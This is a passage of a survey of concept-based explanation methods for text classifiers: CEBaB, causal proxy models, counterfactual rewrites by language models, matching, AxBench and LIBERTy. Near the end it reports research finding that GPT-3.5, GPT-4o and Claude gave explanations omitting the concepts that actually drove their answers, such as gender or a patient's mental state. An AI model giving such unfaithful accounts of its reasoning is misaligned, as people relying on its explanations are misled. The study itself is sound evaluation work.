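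Two other experiments are better evidence. Removing $L_{\text{hidden}}$ while keeping the other losses raised the L2 distance for BERT from 0.45 to 0.79. The team also used the same edits to estimate one average effect for each concept and new value, and predicting that average for every review gave a distance of 0.80. So a method has to learn how the effect depends on the particular review, as the proxies do.

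### Asking GPT-3 for the edit

The team also tested a method that requires no training. They asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model from 2020, to rewrite each review, then ran the model being explained on both versions. The prompt contained six examples of human edits that made the requested change. In one case, GPT-3 turned an unresponsive, misinformed server into an attentive one and left the descriptions of the food and ambiance unchanged.

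When given human edits as examples, GPT-3 ties with both proxies on L2 distance for BERT and comes close for RoBERTa and GPT-2. For the LSTM, it beats both proxies on all three distances. It also estimates effect sizes better than the hidden-state proxy for all four classifiers, though some of these gaps are smaller than the variation between training runs.

GPT-3 does much worse on L2 with matched reviews, which the team takes as a sign that proxies work better with poor counterfactuals. The prompts suggest a simpler reason, that GPT-3 copied the pattern in its examples, each of which presented one person's review as a rewrite of somebody else's. Given a complaint about average food at a celebrity chef's restaurant, it returned a single new sentence that called the service amazing and the food alright. The L2 score of 0.71 for BERT therefore reflects misleading examples and is a poor measure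 of GPT-3's ability to edit.

The team thought GPT-3 might be too slow and expensive for some uses. Their roughly 4,000 rewrites cost about $50 for each set of examples, or just over a cent per rewrite. But the rewrites work for any explained model, whereas each model needs its own proxy and a new one whenever its owner retrains it. The proxy starts as a copy of the model, so a large model would need an equally large proxy. Later researchers developed the idea of asking a language model for the edit much further.

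### Deploying the proxy itself

The hidden-state proxy has a slot for each concept, but these slots don't show where the explained model represents those concepts. The team chose the slots, and the losses only train the proxy to match the explained model's outputs. As a baseline, they swapped the same 192 numbers inside the original BERT classifier, without any proxy training. The cosine distance was 0.86, against 0.36 for the trained proxy, so the original classifier evidently doesn't keep its concepts in those places.

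The team's answer is to deploy the proxy in place of the original, so that the slots belong to the model people use. The proxy must then be about as accurate as the original, and most are. The BERT classifier has a macro-F1 (an F1 score that counts each rating equally) of 0.70 on the star ratings, and its proxies score between 0.67 and 0.70. The main exception is the LSTM's input proxy, which scores 0.54 after training on edits, compared with 0.60 for the original LSTM.

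A deployed proxy must also explain its own behaviour. To test this, the team calculated the ICaCE-Error with the proxy's outputs in place of the original classifier's. For BERT, with training on human edits, the L2 distance fell from 0.45 to 0.42 for the input variant and to 0.38 for the hidden-state variant. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* reports that both variants explain themselves better than they explain the original. This holds for most of the results, but not for the input variant trained on matched reviews. Its twelve self-explanation scores and their standard deviations are identical to those for explaining the originals, which looks like a copying error.

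The team also used the slots to measure which words influence a prediction through a given concept. They adapted integrated gradients, which assigns each input word a share of the output, to count only influence passing through one slot. Their example is a review that complains of loud music and tasteless decorations but praises friendly waiters and delicious pasta. In a proxy trained with the swaps, "loud" counts most strongly against a positive rating through the noise slot, and "friendly" and "waiter" count in favour through the service slot. "Delicious" also counts in favour through the service slot, which is wrong because it describes the food. The original classifier shows no such pattern.

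That proxy, however, was trained without the loss that teaches a classifier to read the slots. The example is only one sentence, but the full version gets the sign wrong for one of its four concepts. The total influence through the food slot is −0.88, although the review's only opinion of the food is that the pasta was delicious. The word "tasteless" may be the cause, since reviewers use it more often about food than about decorations.

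A small experiment on removing concepts points to the same weakness. The team replaced the food slot with one from a review that doesn't mention food, to make the predicted rating depend less on food. The correlation between food and the predicted rating fell by 57.5%, but the correlations for other concepts changed too, so the slots don't separate the concepts cleanly.

*DiConStruct* (2024) also trains a second model to imitate a black-box model, but its explanations include a causal graph of how the concepts influence one another.

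### Changing the text or changing the network

Interchange interventions come from research on the mechanisms inside networks, which has a different goal from CEBaB's. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced the training method that the hidden-state proxy adapts. They start with a simple algorithm, match each of its variables to part of a network, and make the same swap in both. If the outputs agree for every possible swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning it correctly describes, at a simpler level, how the network computes its answer. The share of swaps for which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

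Their smallest example shows why correct answers are not enough. A network should output "true" only when both of its inputs, $a$ and $b$, are 1. It has two hidden units,

$$h_1 = 0.45a + 0.05b, \qquad h_2 = 0.05a + 0.5b,$$

and it outputs "true" when $h_1 + h_2 > 1$. All four possible inputs give the right answer. The proposed algorithm stores $a$ in the first unit and $b$ in the second. Now run the network on $a=0, b=1$, but replace $h_1$ with its value for $a=1, b=0$, which is 0.45. According to the algorithm, both stored values are now 1, so the output should be "true". The network computes 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and outputs "false". In total, 6 of the 32 possible swaps fail, for an accuracy of 81.25%. A single training step on one failed swap raised it to 100% without changing the network's answers on ordinary inputs.

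In that work, the algorithm supplies the correct output for each swap. The proxies have no such algorithm, so they use the explained model's output on the edited review instead.

CEBaB changes the text and observes the output, so it can't distinguish between two networks that produce the same outputs in different ways. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) therefore classes estimating concept effects as behavioural evaluation, separate from methods that swap internal states. It criticises LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's outputs, because one cannot infer anything about the network's causal structure from matching outputs. The same criticism applies to using a causal proxy to explain the original classifier, even if the proxy keeps each concept in a separate slot.

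Swapping internal states can put a network in a state that no input would produce, as in the example above, so the effect of a swap may differ from that of any real change to a review. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that internal interventions support claims about average effects over a set of prompts, but that claims about what a model would have done on one particular prompt remain largely unverifiable without "controlled supervision". CEBaB's edit pairs are an imperfect form of such supervision. Researchers can use them to check a prediction about a single review, to the extent that they trust the edit. *LIBERTy* (2026) keeps this text-level approach but generates the changed texts differently.

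### Detecting and steering concepts

Much recent work on hidden states instead tests whether a direction in them can detect a concept or make a model write about it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for both tasks on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts for each layer studied. For detection, a method must distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that do not. For steering, it changes the hidden states while the model answers an instruction, usually by adding a direction to them. Another language model then rates the answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: the concept's presence, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

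A linear probe averaged 0.940 on detection, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.098 out of 2 on steering. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on steering, higher than any method that changed hidden states.

Sparse autoencoders did poorly at both detection and steering, scoring 0.695 and 0.165 respectively. These networks re-express a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and researchers then label the features with concepts. When Wu and colleagues instead picked the feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly to 0.157.

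Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the autoencoders did worse because their features were poorly labelled. They matched features to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches per forum. On several forums, steering with these features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but remained below prompting. Dropping the one selection step that measured a feature's effect on the output made little difference, which suggests that features that detect a concept can also steer toward it more often than AxBench implied. Their test was easier in one respect, because they kept the concepts that the features matched best, while AxBench started from a fixed list. Prompting also scored higher on their concepts. Their result is good evidence that some features steer well, but weaker evidence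 that such a feature exists for any given concept.

Success at either task doesn't imply a low ICaCE-Error. A direction that detects criticism of the food may have no influence on the predicted rating, as the experiments with probes showed. Steering does show influence, but AxBench chooses the strength that produces the best-rated answers, whereas CEBaB uses the edited review to determine how large the effect should be. Suppose that adding a "bad food" direction lowers every predicted rating by two stars. The direction controls the classifier, but it may not estimate the effect of an edit correctly. Editing a glowing review to criticize the food might lower its predicted rating by two stars, while the same edit to a review that already complains about everything else might barely change the rating. The direction would then greatly overestimate the effect on the second review.

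*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) proposes measuring how consistent the effects of changing a feature are across contexts. This would help identify directions whose effects vary too much to summarise in one number. But a direction with perfectly consistent effects could still fail on CEBaB, because the true effect of a concept varies from review to review.

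## Generated counterfactuals, matching and the dispute over human edits

A rewritten review can help explain any model, unlike a causal proxy. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) therefore focused on finding a good replacement for the missing counterfactual text. They either generated one with a language model or searched for one in a pool of real reviews.

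### Rewriting a review or finding a substitute

The prompt for a rewrite names the concept to change and the confounders to keep fixed. In CEBaB, when the concept is service, the confounders are food, ambiance and noise. Gat and colleagues gave this task to ChatGPT, both without examples and with three human edits as examples. They also trained T5, a much smaller language model, on CEBaB's pairs of original reviews and human edits.

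If one concept influences another, the prompt also has to specify which effect to measure. In their example, a patient describes a cough and a sore throat that the cough may be causing. To measure the direct effect of the cough, they told GPT-4 to weaken the cough and keep the sore throat as it was. To measure the total effect, they told it that the cough could affect the throat. GPT-4 then made the sore throat milder in one rewrite and left it almost unchanged in another.

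ChatGPT took about 2.5 seconds per review, while searching a pool took 0.03 seconds. For the search, Gat and colleagues trained an encoder, a network that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that good substitutes have numbers similar to the original's. The table shows the order they wanted for substitutes for the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" when changing the service to good.

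| Desired rank | Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rewrite with the right change | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. |
| 2 | Real review with the right labels | A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service. |
| 3 | Rewrite with the wrong change | Excellent lobster and rude waiter. |
| 4 | Real review with the wrong labels | Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food. |

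The encoder learns this order from a contrastive loss. If $s$ is the cosine similarity between two encoded texts and $\tau$ a constant, the loss for a review $x$, a set of better texts $X_+$ and a set of worse ones $X_-$ is

$$L(x, X_+, X_-) = -\log \frac{\sum_{x_+ \in X_+} e^{s(x, x_+)/\tau}}{\sum_{x_+ \in X_+} e^{s(x, x_+)/\tau} + \sum_{x_- \in X_-} e^{s(x, x_-)/\tau}}.$$

The loss is small when $x$ is closer to the better texts than to the worse ones. The full loss has one term for each of the six pairs formed by the four kinds of text. ChatGPT generates the rewrites used in training, but the trained encoder runs without ChatGPT.

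### Results on CEBaB

Gat and colleagues explained five models that predict star ratings. They trained three of them (DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa) on the reviews and asked the other two, both versions of Meta's Llama 2, for a rating. The table shows the mean of CEBaB's three distances over all five models. A random match is any review with the desired value of the changed concept.

| Method | One substitute | Average of ten |
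|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human edits | **0.28** | **0.24** |
| ChatGPT with examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Learned matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Approx | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matching with an encoder trained on ratings | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random match | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting is the most accurate method by a wide margin. Learned matching is more accurate than Approx, but the quality of the pool it draws matches from limits it. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the pool, the error of learned matching fell to 0.09, because it usually retrieved the same edit that CEBaB uses as the reference. With the ordinary pool, an encoder trained without rewrites did almost as well as the full version.

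Averaging ten substitutes helps every method. Gat and colleagues attribute this to the errors of individual substitutes cancelling out. But ten random matches together do nearly as well as a single learned match, so the substitutes needn't be good. Part of the gain probably comes from averages being shorter vectors, which add less error when they point the wrong way. Averaging too many substitutes raises the error again. For DistilBERT, the error of learned matching fell until about the twentieth match and then rose, and with a hundred matches it was as high as with one.

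### Ranking concepts correctly

For some purposes, the order of the effects matters more than their exact size. Someone checking a hiring model may only need to know whether gender influences it more than experience does. Gat and colleagues call a method order-faithful if it ranks any two concept changes correctly on average. If $S(C)$ is the method's score for a change in concept $C$, this means

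$$\mathbb{E}[S(C_1)] > \mathbb{E}[S(C_2)] \iff \mathrm{CaCE}(C_1) > \mathrm{CaCE}(C_2).$$

A method that triples every effect would still pass.

They prove that methods based on approximated counterfactuals are always order-faithful. The proof assumes that the explained model's output on the approximated counterfactual equals its output on the true counterfactual plus an error that averages zero, so the expected score equals the CaCE. The proof depends almost entirely on this assumption. A language model that exaggerates complaints about food and softens complaints about noise would violate it, and the method could then rank the two concepts wrongly.

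The theorem also shows that a hidden confounder can always produce misleading results for a method that uses only existing texts, the model's outputs on them and the labels of the changed concept. Suppose that better food raises a model's prediction by two stars, better service raises it by one, and reviews mention a crowded car park if, and only if, they criticise the food. A second model makes the same predictions but also adds two stars for bad food and subtracts two for the car park. These adjustments cancel on every existing review, so the two models' outputs are identical. But if someone changes a review's criticism of the food to praise and leaves the car park in, the second model no longer adds two stars for bad food but still subtracts two for the car park. The effect of better food is then 2 − 2 = 0 stars, less than that of better service.

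Matching would also miss this, because no review in the pool combines good food with a crowded car park. The guarantee therefore covers matching only where the substitutes give the right output on average. A language model can create the missing combination by rewriting a review, provided it keeps the mention of the crowded car park unchanged.

### Texts from a specified process

Gilat Toker and three colleagues object to using human edits as the reference. Two of them, Nitay Calderon and CEBaB co-author Roi Reichart, had worked on the rewriting method. The group's benchmark, *LIBERTy*, appeared in the Findings of the ACL conference in July 2026 and uses texts from a process that they specified completely.

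A causal graph and a set of equations first determine the concepts. In the dataset of job applications, for example, education depends on race $R$, age group $A$, gender $G$ and random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$E = \mathrm{round}\big(0.4\,(R + A + G) + \varepsilon\big),$$

with values below 0 or above 3 moved to the nearest limit. A white woman aged 33 to 44 has $R=2$, $A=1$ and $G=0$. If her noise is 0.2, the sum is 1.4, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. GPT-4o then writes her personal statement from the full list of concepts, a persona (invented facts about her motives and skills) and a template (the outline of a real statement).

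To make a structural counterfactual, the team changes one concept and keeps the noise, persona and template the same. If the applicant becomes a man, the sum rises to 1.8 and the degree becomes a master's. The new degree can change the applicant's work experience, socioeconomic status, volunteering and certificates. GPT-4o then writes a new statement from the new values. The team turns off GPT-4o's random sampling so that chance differences in wording don't add to the effect.

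| Dataset | Text | What the explained model predicts | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No, verbal or physical violence | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Patient's request for advice | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | Applicant's personal statement | One of three levels of quality | 998 |

The texts average more than 300 words, much longer than CEBaB's reviews. The team explained five models. They trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a small version of Qwen 2.5 on each task, and used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o without training them.

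### The ranking reverses

*LIBERTy* reports the same average of three distances and a version of order-faithfulness for single texts. This measure tests whether the method correctly predicts which of two possible changes to the same text would raise the probability of each class more. Guessing would score about 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1.

| Method | Error, violence | Error, disease | Error, CVs | Average error | Order-faithfulness |
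|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Approx | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with an encoder trained on the label | **0.32** | **0.36** | **0.35** | **0.34** | **0.74** |

All five matching methods the team tried had a lower average error than rewriting, the opposite of the result on CEBaB. The team did not test Gat and colleagues' learned matching method.

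They attribute this to people and language models both changing a concept by making small edits to the text. On this view, a test against human edits is "an evaluation of how well models mimic human editing" and does not assess causal effects.

### Does CEBaB reward imitation?

Some CEBaB results fit this criticism. T5 is far smaller than ChatGPT but beat it after training on edits from the same project, and ChatGPT did better when shown a few of those edits. However, ChatGPT's error was only 0.32 without any examples, so learning the workers' particular habits explains little of rewriting's lead. People and language models may still share habits that neither learned from CEBaB.

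But CEBaB compares the explained model's outputs, and two edits with no words in common can have the same effect on the output. The change in a classifier's prediction after a human edit is a causal effect of that edit, though it may be wrong to attribute all of it to one concept. In the Shorebreak reviews, for example, more than the ambiance seems to have changed, and a language model that made the same unintended change would get credit for repeating the mistake. The charge that CEBaB doesn't measure causal effects goes too far, but the warning about such side effects is fair.

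LIBERTy's counterfactual texts also change more than the intended concept. In one published pair, an applicant's socioeconomic status changes from low to medium, and the new statement adds that she has led teams and increased client engagement. Under the benchmark's definition, these additions are part of the effect, because GPT-4o is part of the process that generates the texts. A careful edit that changed only her background could therefore score badly. Matching has an advantage here because GPT-4o also wrote every text in its pool, while Gemini wrote the rewrites. The LIBERTy team gives this shared origin as a reason for matching's success. That success could equally mean that LIBERTy rewards resemblance to GPT-4o's writing, much as CEBaB may reward resemblance to human writing.

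CEBaB holds the other concepts fixed and so measures a direct effect, whereas LIBERTy lets a change alter other concepts downstream and measures the total effect. The prompt listed the concepts that might need adjusting, but without the equations Gemini had to estimate by how much. This may explain some of its errors on CVs and nurses, but it can't explain why rewriting did worst on the disease dataset, where five of the seven symptoms influence no other concept.

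That result remains hard to explain. The team compared prompts only on CV screening, so the chosen prompt may suit medical posts less well. For Llama 3.1 on the disease data, rewriting's order-faithfulness was 0.10, far below what guessing would give. Rewrites that left Llama's prediction unchanged could produce such a score if ties count as errors. The matching methods also averaged over three texts, while the paper mentions no averaging for rewriting. On CEBaB, however, averaging even ten rewrites lowered the error by only 0.02 to 0.04.

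Matching with an encoder trained on the task's labels performed best overall on LIBERTy, but on CEBaB, where the labels are ratings, it was no better than a random match. The team suggests that training on the label helps an encoder find texts that are similar in task-relevant ways, but this should have helped on CEBaB as well. The method's success on LIBERTy also depends strongly on the explained model. Its error is 0.16 for DeBERTa, which has the same architecture as the encoder and learned the same task, and 0.48 for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o on CV screening, rewriting has the lowest error of any method, 0.43.

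Having people edit some of LIBERTy's texts would test the charge more directly. If careful human edits also scored badly, the cause would more likely be how LIBERTy generates its texts than a weakness of language models.

### The case for synthetic texts

The team defends synthetic data mainly by arguing that an explanation should describe the model, whatever the world is like. If a classifier reacts to a nurse's age, a good explanation should report this even if the graph is wrong about nurses. The argument is sound, but it also applies to CEBaB, because a classifier's reaction to a human edit is just as real.

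The LIBERTy team also asked 13 people to check the texts. These readers found 94% of the intended concept values in them, and gave the pairs 4.44 out of 5 for how plausibly the same person could have written both in parallel worlds. The CV screening texts scored lowest, at 85% and 4.07. The team also points out that language models write a growing share of the text that other models read. Together, these points make LIBERTy a reasonable test for explanations of models that read generated text. They don't establish that the methods that did best on LIBERTy would also do best on text written by people, and other methods beat them on CEBaB's reviews.

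*LIBERTy* also uses its pairs to measure how strongly each concept influences a model. It reports that Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o react less to race, gender and age than the trained models do, although GPT-4o reacted more strongly to race in the nurse interviews than any other model. It suggests safety training as the reason for the weaker reactions, but the trained models learned from labels that the equations tie to these concepts, which could produce the same difference.

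### Comparing effects with stated reasons

Researchers have since used measured concept effects to check what language models say about their own decisions. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) begins with a question about two candidates for a nursing job. GPT-3.5 preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

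To do this systematically, they had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and rewrite the question with one concept removed or replaced. They collected 50 answers to each version from the model under study. The effect of concept $C$ in question $x$ is the average divergence between the answers after and before the change:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{c' \in V} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{C \to c'})\ \|\ P(Y \mid x)\big).$$

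Here $V$ is the set of alternative values, $P(Y \mid x)$ is the probability of each answer, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when these probabilities don't change. They then counted how often the model's explanations implied that the concept had mattered. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between the two quantities across concepts, so a faithful model cites the concepts that influence it most. Because each question has only a few concepts, they used a statistical model to pool information across questions.

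| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

There were only 30 questions of each kind, and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the ranking of these 2024-era models means little. The individual cases are more informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. All three models nearly always chose neither man, and the GPT models' explanations cited the question's ambiguity. When Matton and colleagues removed the references to wealth, the question was no clearer, but both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered a safety response that the explanations omitted.

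In a medical case, a patient's mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers more than any other concept, with an effect of 0.32, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

These findings depend on the quality of GPT-4o's rewrites, which Matton and colleagues found generally good but sometimes wrong. If a rewrite that removes the men's wealth also changes something else, the method attributes the whole effect to wealth. The dispute over side effects therefore also applies here, although the simple gender swap is unlikely to change much else.

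Some recent work uses CEBaB only as a set of labelled reviews. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a classifier that finds its own concepts and bases its predictions on them. They used CEBaB to compare its accuracy and F1 score with those of classifiers trained on concept labels. A classifier can do well on both measures even if its concepts misrepresent how its prediction would change if a review were edited. Testing for this would require CEBaB's edit pairs.
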